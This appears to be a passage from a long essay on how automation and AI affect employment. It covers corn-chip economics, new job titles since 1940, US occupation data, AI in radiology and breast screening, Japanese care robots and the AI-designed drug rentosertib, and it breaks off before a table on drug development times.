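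Services accounted for less than 60 per cent of American jobs in the 1950s, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Who Makes Up the Labor Force*. Much of the world is still at an earlier stage, with roughly a quarter of the world's workers in farming and nearly another quarter in industry. O'Reilly's first premise, that most work is not goods production, therefore holds for rich countries, but worldwide only about half of workers are outside goods production.

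### The price of a bag of corn chips

Benjamin Jones uses the price of corn to show where the money and the jobs went. Thanks to the combine harvester and other machines, a pound of corn kernels costs about 10 cents at the farm, while a one-pound bag of corn chips costs about $4. He attributes the difference to the steps between the farm and the customer, such as transport, storage, processing, packaging and running the shop, rather than to a large markup. These steps still take a lot of labour. Nobody has invented a machine that saves as much labour in stocking shelves, or in changing a flat tyre on a delivery truck, as the combine saved in harvesting.

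If farmers gave their corn away, the bag of chips would still cost $3.90. Making all the later steps 10 per cent cheaper would save the customer 39 cents, almost four times as much as free corn would. Once harvesting became cheap, improving it further could save little, and most of what people paid for food went to those who drove, packed and sold it. Benjamin Jones concludes that "the economy is largely a story of what we do badly". This shift in spending is an example of Baumol's cost disease.

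He concludes that if AI takes over a task, workers should hope it does the task far better than they did. Its output then becomes so cheap that people spend hardly anything on it and have more money for the things humans still do.

### Machines that are only slightly better

By the same reasoning, a mediocre machine is bad for workers. Suppose a farmer pays labourers £100 to thresh his wheat by hand, and a machine can do it for £95. He switches, and the labourers lose £100 in wages. The people who make and own the machine get £95, which leaves only £5 to make bread cheaper or hire anyone else. If the machine did the job for £5, there would be £95 to spend elsewhere, much of it on things that people make or do. Acemoglu and Restrepo warned of machines that displace many workers and add little output. Benjamin Jones adds that such machines take a large share of spending because they are expensive.

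He thinks AI will usually meet this threshold, since computers are fast and electricity costs much less than wages. His smartphone can multiply four-digit numbers about 500 billion times a minute, while a person needs about a minute for one. The argument is convincing for work that consists of calculation, but less so for a robot that stacks shelves, which would need motors, repairs and floor space and might cost only a little less than a shop assistant.

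Threshing machines also supply his main historical warning. In England in 1830, threshing by hand was gruelling, but it gave farm labourers an income in winter. Threshing machines spread quickly and took that income away. In the Captain Swing riots, labourers destroyed the machines, burned buildings and threatened landowners and parish officials. They had other grievances too. They could not vote, and in the preceding decades landlords had enclosed common land that poor families used, which left those families dependent on wages. Areas with more jobs outside farming had few riots or none.

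England in 1830 had plenty of work that no machine could do, but a labourer in a village with one kind of employer could not easily move to it. Benjamin Jones also points out that a person who was very good at the old job may end up in a worse one, even if workers as a group gain. The 25-fold rise in income took more than two centuries, and the rioters gained little from it.

### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

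Truck drivers and shelf stackers do work that would have made sense to an eighteenth-century carter or shopkeeper. Other workers moved into jobs that nobody had before. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, set out to count them, because they thought that most research on automation wrongly treats the set of human tasks as fixed. (Charles Jones and Tonetti's model, with its unchanging list of tasks, is a later example.)

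Autor and colleagues took their evidence from the indexes of job titles that the US Census Bureau uses to classify what people write on census forms. The bureau updates the index as new titles turn up. If "wind turbine technician" appears in one edition but not the previous one, it counts as new work. They compared editions over eight decades and linked the new titles to census records of who worked in which occupation. They also used patent texts to separate inventions that do an occupation's tasks from inventions that make its output more useful or valuable.

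"New Frontiers: The Origins and Content of New Work, 1940–2018" found that about 60 per cent of people working in 2018 had job specialties that appeared after 1940. Until 1980, much of the new work was in factory and clerical jobs with middling pay. Since then it has been mainly in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid service jobs. New work tends to appear where inventions complement an occupation or where demand for its output rises, and automation slows the creation of new work.

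Wladawsky-Berger (2024), who discusses the study on his blog, describes how this happened in banking. A bank clerk's job has changed greatly since 1940 because cash machines took over most of the routine handling of money, and information technology let more of the staff sell credit cards, loans, mortgages and investments.

The 60 per cent figure is based on new job titles, which do not always mean new tasks. Some titles divide an old occupation more finely or give it a grander name. Autor and colleagues also found that automation has reduced demand for the affected occupations more strongly in the last four decades than before, while the boost from complementary inventions has not grown to match. Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion using a different method.

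### Shorter hours and longer schooling

People took some of the labour that machines saved as free time instead of putting it into new jobs. The average American man's working week fell from 62 hours in 1870 to just over 40 in 1960. At the same hourly wage, a man who went back from 40 hours to 62 would earn about 55 per cent more. That is a lot of income to give up, though small next to a 25-fold rise. Americans took most of the gain as goods and services, and since 1960 they have taken nearly all of it that way.

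O'Reilly counts education as another reduction in working time. In the nineteenth century, children who would once have had jobs went to school instead. The spread of high schools later added six years of schooling, and college added two to four more for those who went.

Unpaid work at home, most of it done by women, fell even more sharply, from 58 hours a week in 1900 to 14 in 2011. This counts against Hanauer's claim that work will last as long as problems do. People still have dirty laundry, and they probably wash their clothes more often than in 1900, but laundry takes fewer hours of human labour because machines do most of the washing. Families also pay other people to do some of the cooking and childcare they used to do themselves, so part of the 44-hour drop turned into paid jobs.

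### What people do now

The second premise of the argument is that much of the work outside goods production exists to solve problems. The largest occupations are a reasonable place to test it. These are the ten largest in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for the largest occupations, May 2025* (2026):

| Occupation | Jobs (millions) |
|---|---|
| Care aides, mostly in people's homes | 4.3 |
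| Sales staff in shops | 3.9 |
| Fast food and counter staff | 3.9 |
| General managers | 3.5 |
| Registered nurses | 3.4 |
| Cashiers | 3.1 |
| Labourers who move freight and stock by hand | 3.0 |
| Shelf stackers and order packers | 2.8 |
| Customer service staff | 2.6 |
| General office clerks | 2.5 |

Together, these occupations make up 33 million jobs, about a fifth of those in the survey, which leaves out the self-employed and most farm workers. Care aides and nurses, who work on problems such as illness and disability, hold 7.7 million of these jobs. Most of the other workers sell, serve, carry or file things.

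The pattern is similar across whole industries. In 2025, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, health care and social assistance employed 24.5 million people, or 14 per cent of all workers, and schools and universities employed 14.9 million. Firms and institutes that specialise in scientific research and development employed only 0.92 million, less than a quarter of the number of fast food and counter workers. The research figure leaves out scientists whom universities and manufacturers employ directly, but research would be a small part of employment even if the true number were several times larger.

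Retail, by comparison, employs 15.4 million people, restaurants and bars 12.3 million, and transport and warehousing 6.6 million. Another 8.5 million work for administrative and support firms, which supply temporary staff, security guards and cleaners. These four groups account for about 31 per cent of the employee jobs outside goods production, and health care and social assistance for about 18 per cent.

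Much of the work outside production consists of handling goods. Shops, wholesalers, transport firms and warehouses employ 28 million Americans, while farms, mines, building sites and factories employ 23 million. As in the corn-chip example, but across the whole economy, many workers moved into packing, transporting and selling goods when machines took over making them.

A defender of O'Reilly could argue that hunger is a problem too, and that supermarkets help to solve it. The argument has some merit. The 670,000 people who work in pharmacies count as retail workers, but patients would miss them as much as they would miss nurses. The classification can also mislead in the other direction. Most of the country's 850,000 medical secretaries work for health care employers, but they spend much of their day on appointments and billing. A dental receptionist helps to get teeth fixed in roughly the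 sense that a truck driver helps to feed people. The weakness of Hanauer and Beinhocker's broad definition is that counting everyone who helps with a solution would include almost any job.

A generous count of workers in problem-solving jobs would include everybody in health care, social assistance, education and research, which is about 40 million people, or a little under a quarter of all workers. Adding engineers, repairers, refuse collectors and firefighters would raise the figure somewhat. So the premise holds if "much" means a quarter or a third, but the workforce as a whole has not finished making goods and moved on to disease and climate change.

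### What official surveys record about problem-solving

The US government also asks employers directly how much problem-solving a job involves. Its Occupational Requirements Survey collects data on what jobs demand of people, to help officials decide disability claims. *Minds at work* (Cluskey and Monaco, 2021) explains that the survey counts only problems that take a worker more than five minutes to think through. Looking up an answer, asking a colleague or following a standard protocol doesn't count.

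In the 2020 figures, 76 per cent of lawyers and 65 per cent of nurse practitioners have to solve such problems more than once a day. So do 47 per cent of people in architecture and engineering, but only 8 per cent in construction and mining trades. Among customer service representatives, 78 per cent solve them less than once a month or never, as do 91 per cent of nursing assistants. An article by the software company ClickUp on the website of the television station KTVZ, citing the 2022 survey, says that about 14 per cent of all workers solve problems daily.

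Nursing assistants wash, feed and lift patients. This work deals with a problem as directly as anything a lawyer does, yet it seldom requires five minutes of thought. The survey's numbers measure hard thinking, so they don't settle O'Reilly's argument, which is about what the work is for. This matters for automation because a machine that is very good at thinking might help the lawyer's client a great deal and still be unable to lift the patient.

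Hard thinking has also proved difficult to measure. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey Third Wave Testing Report* (2022) describes 90 trial interviews, covering jobs from fast food worker to accountant, that tested a question rating the complexity of a job's problems as low, moderate or high. Many employers misunderstood the question, and the most common answer was "moderate". The bureau dropped the question before the final field test.

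Another official measure is based on O*NET, the Labor Department's database of occupations. QualityInfo's *A Look at New Skills Data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics* explains that the bureau used O*NET to define 17 general skills. According to the bureau, adaptability, attention to detail and interpersonal skill rank highest across all occupations. "Problem solving and decision making", a separate skill on the list, ranks third in five of the fifteen fastest-growing occupations, including nurse practitioner and solar panel installer, and lower in the rest.

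### Whether workers can make the same move again

A combine harvester can only harvest grain. People who left farms could find work in factories, and people who left factories could find it in shops, offices and hospitals, because the machines that replaced them couldn't do the new work. This history shows that an economy can automate most of its jobs and still employ nearly everybody who wants to work, so long as enough other tasks need people. We can't infer from it how many such tasks are left, or how quickly machines will learn to do them.

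Some of the sectors that took in displaced workers are starting to follow farming's pattern of producing more with fewer people. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects American retail output to grow by 29 per cent between 2025 and 2035 with slightly fewer employees. It also projects that office and administrative support will lose about 760,000 jobs and sales about 300,000 between 2024 and 2034, partly because of AI.

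The same projections show total employment rising by 3 per cent. This is not evidence that AI will leave enough jobs, because the economists who make the projections assume full employment in the final year and assume that technology will change the economy at its historical pace. They acknowledge that their methods are not designed for rapid change.

Moving to a new occupation may be easier now than it was for the threshers in one respect, because many jobs take little preparation. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey* for 2025, 32.5 per cent of workers have jobs with no minimum education requirement, and another 39.3 per cent need only a high school diploma. About a third of American jobs take a month or less to learn, according to *The physical exertion requirements of unskilled work*. A paralegal who lost her job to software could probably become a care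 aide within a few months.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) puts the average American wage at $69,770 a year, but eight of the ten largest occupations, including care aides, pay less than $47,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) also projects that private health care and social assistance will account for about 37 per cent of employment growth to 2035, with services for elderly and disabled people alone accounting for more than a tenth of all growth.

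## Health care: reading scans and caring for patients

Illness is the problem that best suits O'Reilly's argument, because it is unsolved and creates very different jobs for millions of people. A radiologist, a doctor who interprets X-rays and other medical images, can do much of the job at a screen. A care aide washes, dresses and feeds people who can't manage alone. Software companies have spent ten years developing software for the radiologist's job, and Japan has spent even longer trying to get robots to help with the aide's.

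### Ten years after Hinton's prediction

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States has since grown by about 10 per cent. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 per cent in a year. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open radiology posts, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. The Mayo Clinic has 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016 and uses more than 250 algorithms alongside them, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't*.

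Hinton was clearly wrong about the job, but the boom is smaller than these numbers make it look. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*, the number of practising radiologists rose from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, or from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a lower figure for pay in 2025, $520,000, up 48 per cent since 2015. American consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same decade, so pay rose by about a tenth in real terms.

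The number of radiologists is also a poor measure of demand, because nobody can become one without a hospital training post, and training often takes five or six years. American hospitals offered 1,208 such posts in 2025, a record, but only 4 per cent more than the year before. Hospitals that want more radiologists therefore have to outbid each other for existing ones. They also give their radiologists more work. Caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. If the number of training posts stays at its 2024 level, *Projected US Radiologist Supply, 2025 to 2055* forecasts about 26 per cent more radiologists by 2055. Radiology Business' *Radiologist shortage will persist into 2055 without counteraction* reports that imaging use should grow by 17 to 27 per cent over the same period, so the shortage would continue. These projections rest largely on population growth, ageing and the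 rate at which radiologists leave, so they are a poor guide to a future in which software reads scans by itself.

Hinton has since explained that he was talking only about image analysis, which is one part of a radiologist's job. His forecast was much more accurate for that task than for the job as a whole.

### Which tasks the software took

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Most perform a single task on a single kind of image, such as checking chest scans for lung nodules. Mousa notes that stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of the models but only a minority of the scans that American radiologists read.

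| Task | Who does it now |
|---|---|
| Deciding which scans are urgent | Software increasingly sorts the list |
| Spotting a common abnormality | Software marks it and a radiologist confirms |
| Writing the report | Software drafts parts and a radiologist signs |
| Advising other doctors and talking to patients | Radiologists |
| Procedures guided by images | Radiologists who specialise in them |
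| Supervising scans and teaching | Radiologists |

Report writing is changing fastest. Rad AI makes a tool that writes a report's conclusions, which saves a radiologist close to an hour a shift. The company projects that its reporting products will reach a fifth of the American market, or more than 80 million examinations a year (Imaging Technology News, *Rad AI Reporting Solutions Projected to Reach 20% of U.S. Radiology Market*, 2026). In June 2026 Aidoc announced that the FDA had given its program for drafting chest X-ray reports "breakthrough" status (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). That status speeds up the FDA's review of a device but does not approve it.

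Some software that spots abnormalities has added work. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) that somebody has to track down every finding the software flags and decide whether it is real.

A 2012 study that Mousa cites followed radiologists in three hospitals and found that they spent 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. If AI did all of that work perfectly, and the other tasks grew in line with the number of scans, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (1/0.64). Hospitals would then need 56 per cent more scans to keep all their radiologists busy, which would take about fourteen years at the recent rate of growth.

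The 36 per cent is probably too low for many radiologists. A reader commenting on Mousa's article objects that many now work remotely and hardly ever meet a patient. The share of radiologists who do no interventional work (procedures guided by live images, such as placing a needle or catheter) rose from a third in 2008 to a half in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). A radiologist who spends 80 per cent of the day reading scans could handle five times as many if software did the reading, and demand is unlikely to grow fivefold.

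### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence on how AI changes the reading of scans comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram (a breast X-ray). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial recruited 105,934 women at four sites from April 2021 to December 2022 and randomly assigned them to the usual double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara rated each mammogram, sent it to either one radiologist or two, and highlighted suspicious areas for them.

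*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson, Sartor and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found and the workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) added the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one.

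| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 29 per cent more cancers. They needed about 181 readings to find one cancer, compared with 419 without AI. The additional cancers included 23 in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. In some women they never would, so not all of the extra detection is a benefit.

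Gommers and colleagues set out to show that the rate of interval cancers with AI was no more than 20 per cent higher than with two radiologists. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the usual rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its aim. But the confidence interval includes 1, so the lower rate with AI could be due to chance.

At least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram. In a news release that AJMC (2026) quotes, Gommers suggested that radiologists could use the time they save for other clinical tasks, which might shorten waiting times. In breast screening itself the saving is hard to absorb. To need as many readings as before, a programme with MASAI's results would have to screen about 80 per cent more women, and cheaper reading doesn't bring more women in, because health authorities invite them by age. Recent guidelines do recommend widening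 the age range. If a programme that now invites women from 50 to 69 extended this to 40 to 74, it would cover about 75 per cent more of them and still need slightly fewer readings than it does today. (The saving in hours may be smaller than the saving in readings, since the mammograms that still get two readers are presumably the harder ones.)

Other researchers have tested replacing more of the radiologists' work with AI. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist with AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone did about as well as the two radiologists. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 review, includes both results.

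That same month the Berlin company Vara obtained European certification for software that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them. About 97 per cent of screening mammograms are normal, though the software will clear only those it classifies as normal with high confidence. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that Vara's main study did not test the software working without radiologists. The study covered 463,094 German women and found that more cancers were detected with AI, but radiologists read all the mammograms and chose when to use the software. Whether any screening programme lets the software report mammograms alone will depend on national guidelines.

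Vara says the program's accuracy was less of an obstacle than showing that the company would notice if performance slipped at a new site or on new equipment. It therefore built a monitoring system that returns a clinic to full human reading when the program's results look wrong. This safeguard depends on having enough radiologists who have kept up their skill at reading scans. A 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy clinics suggests that practice matters. After the clinics introduced AI, their doctors' detection rate for precancerous growths in examinations without AI fell from about 28 to 22 per cent.

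### Why hospitals still compete for radiologists

One explanation for the lasting demand is that the software often failed on ordinary patients. Mousa reports that a model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points outside the hospital that supplied its training data. A radiologist told her of a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. An earlier generation of software did worse. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began paying for computer-aided detection in mammography in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists were using it on about 74 per cent of mammograms. A study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20 per cent more biopsies but detected no more cancer. This explanation would not apply to better AI, and the MASAI results suggest that it largely no longer applies in breast screening.

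Current law and insurance rules also sustain the need for radiologists, even where software could do the task alone. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. Diagnostic errors lead to about a third of American malpractice payouts, and faulty software could harm many patients at once, so some insurers refuse to cover a diagnosis that no doctor has reviewed.

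Better AI gives hospitals a reason to lobby for new billing rules. In March 2026 Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" at once if regulation allowed it. AI would do the first read, and radiologists would check whatever it flagged. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace* also quotes David Lubarsky, the head of another hospital network, who said that when his network's AI clears a woman who isn't at high risk, it is wrong about 3 times in 10,000. That number is hard to judge without knowing how long the hospitals followed the women. In the MASAI trial, about 18 in 10,000 women whose mammograms were read by two radiologists were later diagnosed with an interval cancer.

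Radiologists reacted angrily to Katz. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, said that letting AI read scans alone would immediately lead to deaths. Jack Brunner, the head of radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Given the Swedish results, Suhail's claim is too sweeping for breast screening. But Katz also mentioned X-rays in general, and no evidence as strong as MASAI supports him there.

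Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, prefers an explanation based on tasks. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that when software takes over one or two parts of a complex job, doctors spend more time on the rest. This explanation would still hold if software got better at reading images, although more general AI could take over some of the other tasks too, as it is already doing with reports. The remaining work might also go to people other than radiologists. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Hinton spoke, later worked with co-authors to list five human roles in medical imaging, including choosing which image to take and overruling the machine. Gans recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that they left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles.

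The remaining explanation is that faster reading leads to more scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27 per cent more productive with plain X-rays and 98 per cent more with CT scans, and nobody lost a job. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent, partly because doctors ordered more once the wait for a report fell from three days to half that. Some of the recent growth has less to do with patients' needs. Radiology Business' *Neiman Institute highlights key policy issues and solutions in radiology* reports less imaging in states that made it harder to sue doctors, which suggests that doctors order some scans for fear of lawsuits.

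Better AI would make scans even cheaper and so increase their number, which helps radiologists as long as each scan takes some of their time. Once software reads scans alone, more scans will require more computing but no more work from radiologists, as with the dental receptionist whose whole job has gone to software. Demand for radiologists has therefore lasted partly for temporary reasons. In fields like breast screening, the legal barriers and the software's weak performance could both disappear within a few years. Radiologists would still consult and perform hands-on procedures, but that work may not need as many people.

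### AI in diagnosis and advice

Interpreting an image is a narrower task than diagnosing a patient. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, finds that the evidence for AI helping doctors is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the software only has to flag something visible.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) tested open-ended diagnosis by giving 50 American doctors a set of difficult written cases. Doctors who could use the chatbot GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those with only the usual reference sources scored 74 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who could use it had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them.

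Members of the public did even worse. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong in a described case and where to seek help. On their own, the chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35 per cent, no better than people who used their usual methods. Users often left out important details or missed the right suggestion among several. The chatbots dated from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking users for missing details.

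Results from real clinics are more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covers almost 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a program checked clinicians' notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the program made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. Clinicians still treated the patients, and the benefit was better care rather than less labour.

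In both of the disappointing trials, the weak point was the person between a capable program and the patient. The trials are evidence that people find it hard to work with these systems, but much weaker evidence that the problem needs a person, because a system that questioned the patient well could do without the intermediary.

Patients might still want a human doctor. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only the stated source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed that AI had played a part, even alongside a doctor, and were less willing to follow it. When people don't know the source, the preference can reverse. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, Tu and colleagues (2025) had actors play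 patients in text conversations with either a Google system or a primary care doctor. The actors preferred the AI on 25 of 26 measures, which included politeness and empathy. Doctors don't usually see patients by text chat, so the format favoured the AI.

This resembles the reaction of Susskind's diners, who liked capsule coffee until they learned where it came from. Some patients want a doctor as well as a diagnosis, and better AI won't change that. But neither study asked anyone to pay more or wait longer for a human, and many patients with a worrying lump might prefer an accurate answer today to waiting a month for a sympathetic one. Tonie Reincke, an interventional radiologist in Texas, makes a better case when she tells Quiroz-Gutierrez that a computer can't hold a crying patient's hand.

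### Nurses and care aides

Benjamin Jones expects AI to make clinical decisions much cheaper, but argues that this does not reduce the need for care. People still have to staff the ward, give the treatment and perform the surgery. In MASAI, a small example, the AI group had 76 more women with a cancer diagnosis, each of whom needed further tests and probably an operation. Better detection makes work for nurses and surgeons in the short run, though the total amount of care may not rise, because finding a cancer early can spare a patient heavier treatment later.

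Radiologic technologists position the patient and operate the scanner. In *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Patrick O'Donnell and Mike Jones (2026) estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 600 fewer technologists than expected for its size, with roughly one hire for every four job advertisements. The median pay there is about $142,000, and the job doesn't require a bachelor's degree. Both men run training schemes for such jobs, so they have an interest in the shortage. They also raise the problem that if AI takes over the routine work on which beginners used to learn, a job can survive while the way into it disappears, which headcounts would not show.

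Care aides and registered nurses in the United States outnumber radiologists by about 200 to one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of aides would grow by 17 per cent from 2024 to 2034, adding about 740,000 jobs, more than any other occupation. It projected that the number of registered nurses would grow by 5 per cent.

American employers added a net total of only about 181,000 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau's revised figures from February 2026. Health care added around 33,000 a month, or close to 400,000 over the year, so employment in the rest of the economy shrank. An ageing population and public insurance explain much of the growth in health care, which would probably have happened without any automation. But it fits O'Reilly's argument that an unsolved problem can keep creating jobs when other employers have stopped hiring.

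### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Japan has more old people per worker than almost any other country, and its government has subsidised care robots for years. Some lift residents out of bed, some help them walk, and others are sensors that alert staff when a resident gets up at night.

Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021), in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, studied how robots affected staffing in nursing homes. They used differences in subsidies between prefectures, which gave some homes a reason to buy robots that was unrelated to how well they were run. Simply comparing homes with and without robots would mislead, because a well-run home might both buy robots and attract staff. They found that robots increased employment, adding care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and that homes with robots had less difficulty keeping staff. The monthly pay of regular nurses fell, which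 the economists think reflects a lighter workload, perhaps with fewer night shifts.

In a 2025 follow-up, *Robots and labor in nursing homes*, the same economists tracked homes over time. Employment and retention again rose with robot adoption, most clearly with monitoring robots and among non-regular care workers. Homes that adopted robots also used fewer physical restraints and had fewer residents with pressure sores. This is an association, and the homes may also have been improving in other ways.

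The anthropologist James Wright was less impressed by the robots he saw during fieldwork in a Japanese nursing home, which he describes in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023). Staff had to fetch the lifting robot, set it up, clean it and put it away, and often found it quicker to lift a resident themselves. They also had to supervise the robots meant to entertain residents. His account is compatible with the economists', since the robots complement the staff in both, but in Wright's nursing home they did so mainly by adding to the staff's work.

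None of these machines can do an aide's whole job. The most ambitious attempt is AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid robot that researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo are developing. In a demonstration for Reuters in February 2025, it rolled a man onto his side, a movement that carers use to change a nappy or prevent sores. Its lead researcher expected it to be ready for use in care around 2030, at a price of at least 10 million yen, then about $67,000. Spread over five years, that would be about $13,000 a year before repairs and electricity, well under the pay of an American aide. By the cost rule, nursing homes would have good reason to buy a robot that could do the whole job. At present no robot can safely wash a frightened person with dementia, and aides' jobs are protected only as long as that remains true.

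### Why essential work pays so little

Care work is technically required today, and the people who depend on it would miss it within hours. It does much less well on the remaining test, whether the labour is worth paying a living wage for. The median care aide earned $34,900 a year in May 2024, about 70 per cent of the median for all American workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The median nurse earned $93,600, and one radiologist costs a hospital as much as sixteen aides.

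Aides' low pay is puzzling if bottleneck tasks are expected to pay well. One reason for it is that most people could start as an aide after a few weeks of training, whereas radiologists are scarce because their training takes so long and hospitals offer few training places. Another is that much of the money for home care comes from Medicaid, whose rates limit what agencies can pay, and many of the people who need care have little money of their own. Families who can't afford an aide do the work unpaid.

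Baumol's mechanism should raise pay in care work, but only if nurses and aides could get better-paid work elsewhere. If AI eliminates many office jobs, fewer employers will compete for potential aides, and more former office workers will apply for aide jobs. Aides' pay could then fall behind even if they are still just as necessary and there are more of them than ever.

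## Drug development: what cheap intelligence does not speed up

A good enough drug would make some of the work of nurses and aides unnecessary. Finding one is problem-solving work that takes scientists a great deal of thought. If AI makes that thinking cheap, we might expect to find cures much faster and with fewer people.

Rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has tested this expectation longer than any other drug. The disease scars and stiffens the lungs, and patients typically live for two to four years after diagnosis. Current drugs can slow the scarring but don't reverse it. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI both to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule that targets it. On 9 September 2026, the company announced in a press release that the first patient in the final round of trials had received a dose (Insilico Medicine, 2026,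 *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*).

### Rentosertib from 2019 to 2030

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, called the target, and changing what it does. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found its target. The company's software compared gene activity in tissue from patients, and combined this with scientific papers, trial records and grant applications to rank possible targets. The researchers told it to consider only kinases, a family of proteins that switch others on and off, and to favour new targets that a small molecule could reach. The software ranked a kinase called TNIK first at the end of 2019, according to Proffitt (2026) in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*. Other scientists had linked TNIK to scarring, but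 nobody had studied it as a way to treat this disease.

A second program then generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose shape was already known. Chemists made and tested the most promising ones. The first batch bound tightly to TNIK, but dissolved poorly and broke down too fast in tests with liver tissue. Further rounds of design and testing produced rentosertib, about 18 months after the target was chosen. Insilico Medicine (2026) says that its projects now take 12 to 18 months on average to reach this point, compared with 2.5 to 4 years by traditional methods, and that chemists make only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

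After tests in mice and rats, Insilico gave the drug to 78 healthy volunteers in a Phase 1 trial, which checks safety and how the body absorbs the drug. The Phase 2a trial, with results published in 2025, was the first in patients. It randomly assigned 71 people at 22 Chinese sites to four groups of about 18. For 12 weeks, one group took a placebo and the others took 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* notes that patients could stay on their usual medicines.

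The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and side effects were about equally common in all four groups. Lung function was a secondary measure. On average, the amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by 98.4 mL in the group on 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but with so few patients over 12 weeks it is weak evidence that the drug works. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a 2026 review, treats the drug's efficacy as still unconfirmed.

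The Phase 3 trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks, at about 50 sites. Proffitt calls the design "surprisingly traditional" for a company with so much AI. Insilico's timetable runs as follows:

| Step | Planned end | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit 320 patients | November 2028 | 26 |
| Treat the last patient for a year | November 2029 | 12 |
| Produce first results | December 2029 | 1 |
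| Apply for approval | March 2030 | 3 |
| Wait for the regulator's decision | September 2030 | 6 |

If everything goes well, the drug will be available to patients almost eleven years after the software picked its target. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's chief executive, told reporters that AI speeds up the work until there is a candidate drug, but after that "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

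### If discovery took no time

Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly estimated typical times, costs and success rates in *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010). Their cost estimates are out of date, but the proportions are still useful. The fifth column includes what companies spend on failures. Times are measured from when a company has chosen a target.

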